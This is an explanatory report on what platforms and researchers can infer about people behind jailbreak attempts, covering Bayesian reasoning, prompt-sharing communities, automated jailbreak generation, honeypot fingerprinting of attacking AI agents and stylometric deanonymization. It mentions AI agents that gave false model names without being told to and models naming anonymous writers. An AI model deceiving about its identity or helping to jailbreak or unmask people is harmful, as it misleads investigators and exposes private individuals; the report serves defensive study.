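# Profiling Attackers from Their Prompts: What Can Be Claimed About the People Behind Jailbreak Attempts

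## What a platform sees in a jailbreak attempt, and what it may claim

A jailbreak attempt is input meant to make an AI model produce something its rules forbid. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and some users try to trick or steer them into complying. An attempt may take one message or a long conversation, and many attempts fail.

People who attempt jailbreaks have little in common. Many seem to want erotica. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations between consenting members of the public and OpenAI's GPT models, and three of the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts in the collection are named Narotica, NsfwGPT and EroticaChan. Other users are red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and a few work for criminal groups or governments. The companies that run the models want to tell these people apart, since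 a bored teenager and a propaganda office call for different responses. Profiling means inferring someone's traits, abilities or intentions from data about them. Attribution means judging that a given person, group or state is behind an activity. Platforms use both in threat intelligence, which means collecting and assessing information about attackers so that defenders can act.

### The layers of evidence

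At minimum, a platform has the text of one prompt. A prompt feature is anything measurable in that text, such as its language, spelling, topic or requested task. It can be hard to tell from the text alone even whether a message breaks a rule. When Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic toxicity detectors over their collection, at least one flagged 10.5% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. Hand checks suggested that most messages flagged by only one detector were toxic, so each detector missed many.

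The whole conversation also shows whether the user rephrased a refused request and what they did with the answer. Often there is nothing to add, because 59% of the WildChat conversations consist of a single exchange. Longer ones can still be hard to interpret. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) measured the complexity of 2.2 million public conversations and found that jailbreak attempts and ordinary chats overlap substantially. Its labels are crude, though. A toxic user message followed by a clean answer counted as a failed jailbreak, so a user who merely swore at the chatbot could be counted as well. The researchers also read a sample of chats from sources that include jailbreak communities and found mostly general-knowledge questions and tests of what the system could do. They wrote that these users were "likely" preparing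 a later attempt, but they inferred that intent from harmless text.

An account's history, which covers everything it has done over weeks or months, is informative because people's habits change very little. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through six months of 2024 and found that the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger than the changes within one person's record. A sudden change in an account's habits might therefore mean that somebody else has taken it over, though the study did not test that.

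Account evidence is what the platform knows besides the prompt text. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists name, contact details, date of birth, payment information, IP address, device identifiers, time zone, times of access and uploaded files. Some platforms can also verify the name. Since July 8, 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has been able to require government ID and a selfie from some users, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. The change applies only to consumer accounts, not to business plans or the developer platform (Anthropic, 2026).

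That gap matters because people often use a model through another company's product. A company can build its own chatbot on OpenAI's models through an API, a connection that lets one program call another. OpenAI then has an account for the company, but not necessarily for the people typing. For WildChat, researchers ran two free chatbots on OpenAI's API. They were one customer, but people used the chatbots from more than 200,000 IP addresses.

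Outside reporting is information that reaches the platform from elsewhere, such as public social media posts, journalism, findings from other companies, and tips from security firms. A single case can draw on every layer. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs (services that hide a user's location), uploaded their own work reports, and generated text that then appeared on the social network X. Any one company still has only part of the evidence, because attackers seldom keep to one platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that they may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

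An outside researcher with a prompt dataset usually has the first two layers and a little of the third. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), another large public collection, came from a website that required no registration. Its compilers tried to remove conversations containing personal information and kept the unsafe ones, so a researcher can read the jailbreak attempts but cannot connect them to accounts. WildChat offers slightly more: the time, the country and state, some browser information, and a hash of the IP address, which is a scrambled code that stays the same as long as the address does. Zhao and colleagues did not link a user's conversations to one another, but they noted that others could try to do so with the hashes and browser details.

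Such links are unreliable because some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation and many people can share one address. A profile built from a single hashed address will sometimes combine several people, such as the residents of a university dormitory. To filter out shared networks in a later and larger release of WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson dropped every hashed address that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, or with more than 161 conversations. This removed about 3,100 addresses, fewer than two in a thousand, but roughly a fifth of the conversations. They still call the method "far less reliable" than the logins and cookies that identify Copilot users.

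### Six kinds of claim

From this evidence a platform or a researcher may want to say very different things. In rising order of ambition, the claims are these:

1. These prompts share a writer. The claim links texts and names nobody. It is also ambiguous, because the person who composed a prompt need not be the person who sent it. The prompt known as "Do Anything Now" occurs 2,337 times in WildChat, from 531 users as counted by address. The copies have a common source, and the 531 senders may never have met.

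2. The writer has this skill. This is a claim about an ability, such as devising a new attack or writing working code. It holds only if the sender did the work, since a borrowed prompt displays the ability of whoever made it.

3. The writer has these personal traits, for example an age, a gender, a nationality or a first language. A registration form may state some of them outright. Wording gives only a statistical association with a group, and individuals depart from their groups all the time.

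4. The writer intends harm. The claim reaches past the conversation to a plan, or at least a wish. A novelist, a red teamer and a fraudster can type the same sentence.

5. The writer works for this group. Here the evidence has to show a relation between a person and an organisation, which wording alone can rarely do. For one of its two account clusters (sets of accounts it treats as run by the same people), OpenAI judged that the activity likely served the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, and said it could not establish the operators' "precise institutional affiliation".

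6. The writer is this named person. The claim rules out everybody else alive. A payment card or an identity document can put a name to an account, and it remains to be shown that the person named was at the keyboard.

More ambitious claims are not always harder to establish. A platform that holds a verified passport may know a user's name within minutes but never learn what the user meant to do with an answer. An outside researcher, by contrast, has a fair chance of showing that two texts match but almost no chance of naming anyone. Mistakes also affect claims higher on the list. If an analyst wrongly decides that one person operates two accounts, they will attribute everything known about the first operator to the second, including an employer or a criminal record.

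### How much a signal should move a judgement

Every one of these claims has some probability before anyone looks at the particular case. Evidence then moves it, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. The rule is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false: a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. In that form it reads

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

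The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless for this question, however striking it looks.

In an example with invented numbers, one account in 1,000 on a platform belongs to a propaganda operation in China, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. 90% of the operation's accounts write their prompts in Simplified Chinese, and 3% of all other accounts do. If an account writes in Simplified Chinese, the likelihood ratio is therefore 90/3 = 30, and the posterior odds are 30 to 999. The probability that the account belongs to the operation rises from 0.1% to about 2.9%, which leaves about a 97% chance that it belongs to someone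 else.

Suppose the same account also uses a VPN, as do all of the operation's accounts and 10% of other accounts. That gives a second ratio of 10. Multiplying it by the earlier ratio of 30 gives 300, so the odds are 300 to 999, a probability of about 23%. An investigator might well open a file at that probability.

The multiplication is a mistake. OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China, and if this platform has the same policy, ordinary people there need a VPN too. Suppose 80% of the innocent accounts writing in Simplified Chinese use one. Once the analyst knows the language, the VPN has a ratio of only 100/80 = 1.25, and the probability ends up at about 3.6%. The analyst can multiply two ratios only if one signal doesn't help predict the other, both among accounts for which the claim is true and among accounts for which it is false. Otherwise the analyst has to recalculate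 the second ratio using only accounts that show the first signal. Language, time zone, network address and working hours all partly reflect where a person lives, so four such matches can be little more evidence than one.

The ratio also depends on which alternative explanation the claim is compared with. Two identical jailbreak prompts look like strong evidence of a common operator if the alternative is that two strangers wrote the same words by chance, but the match is nearly worthless if both could have copied the same page, because strangers' prompts would then match too. Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreak prompts in their collection were exact copies of texts circulating online.

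Outsiders also have trouble estimating base rates. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat was "significantly skewed" towards highly proficient users and contained a large amount of automated traffic. The share of jailbreakers or experts in such a dataset is therefore a poor estimate of their share among a mainstream chatbot's users.

### Likelihood and confidence

An investigator rarely has measured ratios and usually reports in words. Intelligence agencies have worked on that vocabulary for decades. In the United States the standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as the directive is titled, ties each expression of likelihood to a range:

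| Probability | Term | Accepted alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Confidence in a judgement is separate from the likelihood of the event. It depends on how much source material there is, how good it is, how sound the logic is and how well the analyst knows the subject. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two. It also requires analysts to state the assumptions an argument depends on and to assess plausible alternative explanations.

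The directive does not define high, moderate and low confidence, but an assessment of foreign threats to the 2020 US election that ODNI (2021) declassified does. High confidence generally means that a judgement rests on consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps and assumptions and little potential for deception, though it may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not sufficiently corroborated. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or of doubtful credibility. Deception is a particular concern with jailbreaks because the sender is already trying to fool a machine and can easily fake a language or a life story.

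Two judgements in that assessment show the difference. The agencies had high confidence that Iran's Supreme Leader "probably" authorised an influence campaign, but low confidence that the foreign cybercriminals who disrupted election preparations "probably" did not act for a state. A reader who saw only the word "probably" would give the two claims equal weight. Analysts can also disagree when confidence is high. The National Intelligence Officer for Cyber dissented from a judgement about China's conduct that the other analysts held with high confidence.

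The system works less well in practice than on paper. A 2019 study from the US government's school for intelligence officers, released by ODNI five years later (National Intelligence University, 2024), found that agencies applied different criteria for the three confidence levels, that most products seemed to default to "moderate", and that senior readers had trouble understanding what a level meant. According to the study, the probability and confidence scales also cannot be fully separated, and pairing "almost certainly" with low confidence is nonsensical because weak evidence cannot support so extreme a probability. Analysts may also rarely use the system. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls thousands of assessments, of which "a tiny percentage" used the ICD 203 framework.

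The directive binds intelligence agencies, but AI companies can use the same words however they choose. OpenAI's June 2026 report uses "likely" for both the accounts' origin in China and the identity of their operators' employer. It gives no percentage, so readers cannot assume that the word means 55–80%.

The distinction is still useful to anyone judging an account. In the worked example, the 3.6% answer depended on a guess that 80% of innocent users writing in Simplified Chinese have a VPN. If the true share were 10%, the probability would be 23%. If it were 100%, the VPN would not be evidence either way, and the probability would stay at 2.9%. That range covers parts of three of the directive's seven bands, from "almost no chance" to "unlikely". An analyst can pick one band if they have measured the share, but if they have guessed it, they should give the whole range and state the guess.

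## Inferring skill from prompts that may be copied or written by AI

The sender of an impressive jailbreak prompt may have copied it or had another AI model write it. An inference about skill therefore depends on how often unskilled people send prompts that good. If they do so almost as often as experts, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the prompt is weak evidence of skill.

### Copied prompts

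People began sharing jailbreak prompts as soon as ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 of them, dated December 2022 to December 2023, from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. The prompts came from 803 accounts, 632 of which (78.7%) shared a jailbreak prompt only once. The researchers concluded that most sharers were amateurs, which is plausible, but the count alone can't establish it because an expert may post once and one person may hold several accounts.

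A small group of 28 accounts was much more active, sharing prompts for more than 100 days. They shared nine prompts each on average, and the most prolific refined and shared 36 over 250 days. When Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts by similarity of wording, they found 131 families of near-copies and variants. Nine in ten families were small, each shared by only two accounts on average. The 11 largest spread through an average of 24 accounts and seven sources each, perhaps because those prompts worked and users passed them on.

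If that explanation is right, the prompts that work best are also the ones strangers are most likely to copy, so a prompt's effectiveness can be a reason to suspect that the sender borrowed it, rather than a sign of skill. Timing is sometimes a better clue. Some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts publicly, and one family of prompts appeared on Reddit 142 days after it appeared on Discord. A platform that receives a prompt months before it becomes public has some reason to think that the sender wrote it or knows who did. By late 2023, some users were packaging prompts and models together on websites, so visitors could use a jailbreak without entering its text themselves.

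Jailbreak prompts now stop working sooner, but people still trade them. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied cybercrime forums. They started from 97,895 threads dated November 2022 to December 2025 and read about 3,200 of them closely. Forum members still request and share jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots, but since late 2024 they have complained that methods are hard to find and usually stop working within days. Someone who sends a working prompt today may have written it, or may just know where to get new ones, which depends more on contacts than on skill.

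Others buy access to "Dark AI" chatbots, supposedly built for crime, which vendors have advertised on the forums. People who said they had developed one much-publicised example admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot running on a freely available model, and that anyone could get the same results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. If such a product relays its customers' requests to a mainstream model, the platform receives the seller's jailbreak and the customer's question in a single message.

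Platforms can check for copying by comparing a prompt with texts already in circulation. A match means the sender probably copied the prompt, unless the sender wrote and published it. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the sender wrote the prompt, because the source may be private, or the sender may have had an AI model reword a public prompt until it no longer resembled the original.

### What inexperienced people can do

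Even without copying, an attempt may take less skill than it seems to. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used social media and word of mouth to recruit 92 people who had used ChatGPT before. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers classed those who answered 1 to 5 as novices and those who answered 6 to 10 as experts, and balanced the sample to include 46 of each. Few participants rated themselves 8 or higher.

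All of them tried to get GPT-3.5, then a standard ChatGPT model, to write a believable fake news story. They could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted. Half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Human annotators then scored the answers by how much forbidden detail they contained.

The experts obtained detailed answers and succeeded several times more often than the novices, some of whom failed at every attempt. But many novices succeeded, and Yu and colleagues concluded that users often succeeded regardless of expertise. One success is therefore weak evidence of even this modest expertise.

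In this experiment too, 41 experts imitated existing jailbreak prompts to some degree. The paper gives this as 95.3%, but 41 out of a group of 46 is 89%. The novices knew less about what was circulating, and their prompts were more varied. In this experiment, an original prompt was, if anything, a sign of inexperience rather than the expertise an analyst might infer from it.

Direct requests for the fake story separated novices from experts better than the participants' cleverest attempts did. Of the 46 novices, 39 asked for the story outright at some point, typically at the start, and were refused. Only 11 of the 46 experts did the same. The likelihood ratio for "novice" is therefore 39/11, or about 3.5, so an analyst who began with even odds would end with about a 78% probability that the person was a novice. A platform that keeps whole conversations can see these refused requests, but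 a researcher who has only a list of successful jailbreaks can't. The ratio would not carry over to a real platform, where people have their own reasons for asking and many who make a forbidden request aren't trying to jailbreak anything.

Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to the participants' best scores (p = 0.116), although with 46 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Full automation made a large difference when Yu and colleagues gave 766 of the participants' failed prompts to an automated system built on a language model, which turned 729 of them (95%) into prompts that worked. Someone using such a system needs almost no skill, and the wording of the final prompt reflects the system.

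GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and one request for fake news does not represent every kind of misuse. Hughes and colleagues interpret the growing frustration on the forums as evidence that safeguards now hinder novices in particular. A successful jailbreak of a current model may therefore be better evidence of skill than a successful jailbreak was in 2023, provided the analyst can rule out copying and automation.

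### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Investigators have long used signs of skill to decide which attackers deserve the most attention. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) tested this practice on accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The study covers 832 of them, selected for having enough detail to classify what each one did.

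They extracted individual actions from a written summary of each account's activity and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of cyberattack methods. The catalogue divides attacks into tactics, which are goals such as stealing credentials, and techniques, which are ways of reaching those goals. The 832 summaries yielded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

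Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score or ARiES, which is the sum of three components:

| Component | Points | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical sophistication, threat intelligence signals and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
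| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, as rated by safety classifiers and investigators |

Security analysts more often multiply such factors, but Guru and colleagues chose to add them because a product is zero whenever any factor is zero. In their example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding tool accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplication would give a risk of zero because the user has no harmful intent, although the company would want to know about the case. The drawback of adding is that the total measures how much a case should worry defenders but does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

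The skill rating is part of the threat component. Claude assigned it after examining the account's prompts and tool use. It considered how much expertise the work required, how skilled the operator appeared, whether the tools were custom-made or off the shelf, and how deep the capabilities went.

The skill rating was a poor guide to the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues removed it from the total, to avoid correlating it with itself, and found a correlation of r = 0.28 with what remained. This means the two share about 8% of their variation (r squared).

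The number of techniques an account used predicted risk no better (r = 0.27, or about 7% of the variance). It also varied little with skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled accounts used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Some low-risk accounts used more than 30, as many as GTG-1002, the suspected state espionage operation that received the maximum risk score.

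The researchers ranked all 832 accounts with and without the skill rating. The two rankings were nearly the same (Spearman's ρ = 0.96, where 1 means an identical order), and the top six accounts kept the same positions.

The kind of help requested was more informative. Fifty-four accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. They scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique was as strong a marker of high risk.

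### How far the correlations reach

The figure of 0.96 is the least informative result, even though it looks like the strongest, because the two rankings share most of their components. If the skill ratings varied a third as much as the rest of the score and had a correlation of 0.28 with it, and the scores were roughly bell-shaped, the two rankings would agree at about 0.96, as they did. If Claude had assigned the skill ratings at random, with the same spread, the rankings would still agree at about 0.94. The result means that the skill rating has little influence on ARiES, but an account's real danger could still depend on its owner's skill.

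The correlation of 0.28 is between risk and how skilled the activity looked, which isn't the same as how skilled the person was. Claude had only prompts and tool use to judge from, and a person can copy these or have a model produce them. A novice who pastes in expert material may get a high rating, and an expert who delegates lazily may get a low one.

Errors in the ratings also push a correlation towards zero. Reliability is the share of a measurement's variation that isn't random error, and the standard correction is

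true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the skill ratings had a reliability of 0.5 and the rest of the score had 0.8 (both invented figures), an observed correlation of 0.28 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.44. The observed correlation could also be too high, because Anthropic produced both the skill ratings and the rest of the score from the same account activity, and an account that simply looked alarming might have got high marks on both.

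The sample causes a separate problem because it contains only banned accounts. Unskilled users with harmless requests are seldom banned, so the unskilled users in the sample are disproportionately those who asked for something alarming, while skilled users may have attracted attention through technique alone. This selection can weaken or hide a link between skill and risk that exists among users in general. The sample also omits the people best at avoiding detection. The requirement for detailed evidence narrowed it further, probably in favour of very active accounts.

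The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the year to 56.1% in the second, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed. They also point to more users seeking help with operating inside networks they had already entered. Better models could also have raised the scores, since the vulnerability component depends on what the model can do. The increase is consistent with attackers becoming more dangerous without becoming more skilled, but also with changes in Anthropic's monitoring and products.

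The study still offers Anthropic, which conducted it, a practical lesson. If the company sorted its cases by apparent skill, it would miss many of the accounts it considers most worrying for other reasons. But a study of transcripts from banned accounts can't establish whether human skill has stopped mattering.

### Sophistication as a sign of who is responsible

Investigators have also used an attack's sophistication to guess the kind of attacker. A polished campaign against many victims used to suggest a well-funded team, perhaps one working for a government. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) concludes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

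The conclusion rests on cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A politically motivated hacker using stolen access keys, several financially motivated individuals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Software that anyone can download now does much of the work of linking the stages of an attack.

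A French-speaking criminal ran an automated system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside, but also exposed the address of one of their own servers and several of their own access credentials. An analyst who saw only the search system would have judged this person's skill very differently from one who saw only the mistakes.

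A handful of such cases can greatly weaken the old inference, because ordinary criminals far outnumber state operators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 ordinary criminals for every state operator, and that 80% of state operators and 5% of criminals run sophisticated campaigns. The likelihood ratio is then 16, and a sophisticated campaign has about a 14% chance of being a state's work. If AI raises the criminals' share to 40% and the state operators' share stays at 80%, the ratio falls to 2 and the chance to about 2%.

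Nobody knows the real shares. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they show that individuals can run such campaigns but not how many do. The evidence from the forums is less dramatic. Hughes and colleagues found that AI coding tools mostly saved time for people who could already program, while beginners got more out of ready-made scripts. Several forum members said from experience that without some knowledge of code, a user can't tell what has gone wrong or what to ask for next.

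The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's cases involve people who got far enough for investigators to notice, while forum posts come from anyone who tried and complained. Forums are also biased, since someone with a profitable method has little reason to post it, and the forum research did not cover state groups or serious organised crime. If Hughes and colleagues are right about the typical user, working malicious code is still some evidence of programming ability, but much weaker evidence that a large team or a government is behind it.

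### Identifying the model and its tools

When AI does the writing, an investigator may be able to identify the AI. Two studies from 2026 attempt this without access to the attacker's account or computer. Their methods are mainly useful to victims and independent investigators, because platform operators already know which of their own models produced an answer.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) studies cyberattacks by AI agents, which are models that act through software. The program that gives an agent tools and runs its commands is called a harness. The researchers built honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to attract attackers, and baited them with things that looked valuable, such as fake login keys. An agent had to supply information that would help identify it before it could reach the bait.

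Some decoys required the agent to state which model it was, as if this were an ordinary step in making a connection. In 32% of runs, agents gave at least one false name without being told to, usually that of a retired model or a meaningless placeholder. The researchers therefore compiled a list of common false names and accepted the first valid name that wasn't on it. This rule identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for accepting the first name given.

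Other decoys made the agent write short passages of prose, such as a log entry explaining why it needed the keys. The researchers had stored an average profile of the short letter sequences each known model tends to use, and they matched each new text to the nearest profile.

The researchers tested 15 models with varied harnesses and attack goals. Names alone identified the right model in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the decoy. Prose alone did so in only 36% to 54%, though random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The combined method, which used the prose only when the agent gave no valid name, reached 90% to 92%. Accuracy barely fell on harnesses or tasks left out of the training data, but it varied between models, from 79% to 100%.

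Harnesses needed different tests, because they leave little trace in the prose. One decoy leaked fake passwords, which some harnesses partly blank out before the model sees them. Each of these harnesses does so in its own format, so the format of a returned password pointed to the harness. The decoy also left a request unanswered for 150 seconds and recorded when the harness gave up. Using such tests, Pasquini and colleagues identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. The strongest evidence identified the harness in 44% of runs and was never wrong. Most of the other correct answers relied on behaviour that the model could also have produced.

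To test deliberate deception, Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a particular false name, and the agents complied in 92% of runs. Accuracy based on names fell from 95% to 8%, and the combined method's accuracy fell with it, because that method accepted any valid name. Accuracy based on prose fell much less, from 81% without the instruction to 77% with it. The researchers then accepted a name only if they had a writing profile for that model, which raised the combined accuracy to 79%. However, all three false names in the test belonged to models without a profile, so this fix would not have caught a false name belonging to one of the 15 models with profiles.

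The prose method always picks the nearest profile it has, so it will mistake an unfamiliar model that conceals its name for a familiar one. The test omits several of the most capable commercial models because they refused to carry out the attacks. The whole approach works only if the attacker finds the decoy and falls for it.

White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, tried to identify the models behind chatbots, including the kind that scammers might use. Their own model held ordinary conversations with a target chatbot, and a classifier then examined the target's vocabulary, punctuation and message lengths. The classifier picked the right model out of six in 98% of cases. It had trained on labelled conversations from the same six models on the same range of topics, so the figure applies when there are a few known candidates and the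 conversations resemble the training data.

The researchers also tried to tell whether two conversations came from the same chatbot, using a method that needs no earlier examples from that chatbot. Conversations came from the same chatbot if they shared both a model and a system prompt, the hidden instructions an operator gives the model. The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Comparing one conversation from each chatbot gave 0.77, and comparing 50 from each gave 0.94.

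Even with those figures, most of the pairs flagged in an investigation could be false matches. With 50 conversations per chatbot, White and colleagues could detect 76.1% of true matches while wrongly flagging 7.3% of non-matches, a likelihood ratio of about 10. If one in every 100 pairs of scam accounts runs on the same chatbot, a flagged pair has less than a 10% chance of being a true match. With a single conversation per chatbot, the ratio is about 4 and the chance is about 4%.

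Results on real conversations were encouraging but harder to interpret. Across five airline chatbots, the AUC was 0.87 for single pairs of conversations after the researchers removed company names and other giveaways. On conversations with suspected scammers it was 0.96, but much of that came from scripted messages that the same accounts repeated word for word, and without the repeats it fell to 0.81. A match there meant only that both conversations came from the same scammer account. Nobody had established which accounts used AI, so the method may partly have been recognising people or their scripts. In a separate test, having another model paraphrase every reply lowered the AUC by about 0.10, though using ten pairs of conversations raised it back to 0.94.

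Neither team tested its method on jailbreak prompts that users send to a chatbot. The idea might also work on those prompts, but they are often short, and a person may have edited them or mixed them with copied text.

Knowing which tools were used can still correct an estimate of skill. If an attack used a popular harness and a widely available model, its code and prose are weaker evidence of the operator's ability. An unrecognized harness might be custom work, which would suggest more ability, or it might be a new product. Neither result identifies the operator, because thousands of people may use the same combination.

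White and colleagues go further and treat a shared model and system prompt as a good proxy for a shared criminal organisation. This assumes that criminals keep their system prompts to themselves. If they sell or copy them, as forum members do with jailbreaks, two unrelated scammers could run identical chatbots. The inference is safer when the instructions are so unusual that two people are unlikely to have the same ones, but it can then also expose people who have done nothing wrong. White and colleagues warn that the distinctive instructions someone writes for a personal assistant could reveal who they are, and they want investigators to use the method only on commercial services and large-scale malicious operations.

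## Identifying or linking writers by their style

Stylometry identifies or compares writers by measurable habits of language. An investigator might use it to link two accounts that sent similar jailbreak attempts, or to identify the person behind an anonymous one. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) traces its forensic use to the 1960s, when Mosteller and Wallace studied the Federalist Papers, a set of eighteenth-century political essays, some of disputed authorship.

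### From word counts to a decision

An analyst first chooses which features of the writing to measure. The most useful are habits that writers rarely notice and that depend little on the topic, such as how often they use "the" or "of". *Occluded Oculus* (2026), a study of how to defeat stylometry, also lists short sequences of letters or words, part-of-speech patterns, and richness of vocabulary. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) adds readability, tone, and an AI model's description of the style.

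Next, the analyst turns the measurements into a distance between two texts. One common recipe is Burrows' Delta. It converts each feature to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for all the texts in the comparison. The distance between texts A and B is the average gap between their z-scores over n features:

Delta = (|z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + … + |zₙ(A) − zₙ(B)|) ÷ n

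Suppose "the" makes up 5% of the words in an average text, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A text with 6% has a z-score of 1 and a text with 4.5% has a z-score of −0.5, so the gap for this word is 1.5. The analyst repeats this for every feature and averages the gaps.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 166 features to compare the writing of AI models. Two random halves of one model's texts were about 0.2 apart. Several new Chinese models were only 0.21 to 0.24 away from a Claude or GPT model, possibly because they had been trained on its output. Two different writers can therefore be almost as close as two samples from the same writer.

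The last step is to choose a threshold, the distance in style below which the analyst calls two texts a match. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, set one using product reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 Amazon customers. They measured style with a neural network instead of hand-picked features. Reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average and reviews by different people 0.37, and a threshold of 0.26 separated the two groups best. The groups still overlapped, because some people's own reviews differed from one another as much as reviews by different people did.

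The AUC in this test was 0.96. If the distances for same-writer and different-writer pairs both followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would misclassify about 11% of each group. That error rate may be tolerable for a single pair. But a platform that compared 1,000 accounts with one another would have 499,500 pairs, and a false positive rate of 11% would link about 55,000 pairs of accounts belonging to different people. A stricter threshold would reduce the false matches but miss more of the real ones.

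### Choosing, comparing and naming

Researchers use stylometry for three tasks, and a good result on one says little about the others.

The easiest task is to compare a text with writing samples from a list of candidates and pick the closest match. There is always a closest candidate, even if the real writer isn't on the list, as was also the case when Pasquini and colleagues matched prose to AI models. Desai and colleagues had this problem when they asked a model to identify reviewers from a public list of 3,672 names. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, but the instructions required a name from it, so at most 84.1% of the answers could be right.

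Comparing two texts to decide whether they share a writer avoids this problem, since "no" is a possible answer. Platforms face this task when they cluster accounts. They don't need the writers' names, but they need a threshold that suits the kind of text. The Amazon threshold might be far too lenient or too strict for chatbot prompts.

Naming a writer is hardest when there is no list of candidates. Zhang and Zhang built an AI agent on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, that searched the web for possible authors of a news article and then compared their styles. The real author was among the agent's candidates 1.2% of the time when it listed 20 and 21.1% of the time when it listed 100. The agent scored zero on the full test of naming authors. When the researchers gave it a database of journalists and their past articles, the list of 20 included the real author 78.1% of the time, so most of the difficulty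 was in finding the right person to compare with.

### Naming a writer from a single text

Newer models can sometimes identify a writer without searching, because they have already learned the writing styles of many people. Desai and colleagues gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of names or writing samples. The model that did best was Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

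Their largest test used 15,136 peer reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' identities, so no model could have memorised the answers. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and did this part of the study alone, to protect the reviewers. Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55.5% of the reviews, or 50.2% if the name had to match exactly.

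The researchers also tested 1,258 recent Reddit comments, each with at least 200 words of the user's own text. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of them. The share depended heavily on how active the user had been in that community over an earlier period of 12 months:

| Posts and comments in the community | Comments tested | Right username |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% |
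| 51–200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

Accuracy also varied by topic. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of comments in a community about C++ programming, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may include more programming discussions in their training data. The model named 26% of the 860 users at least once.

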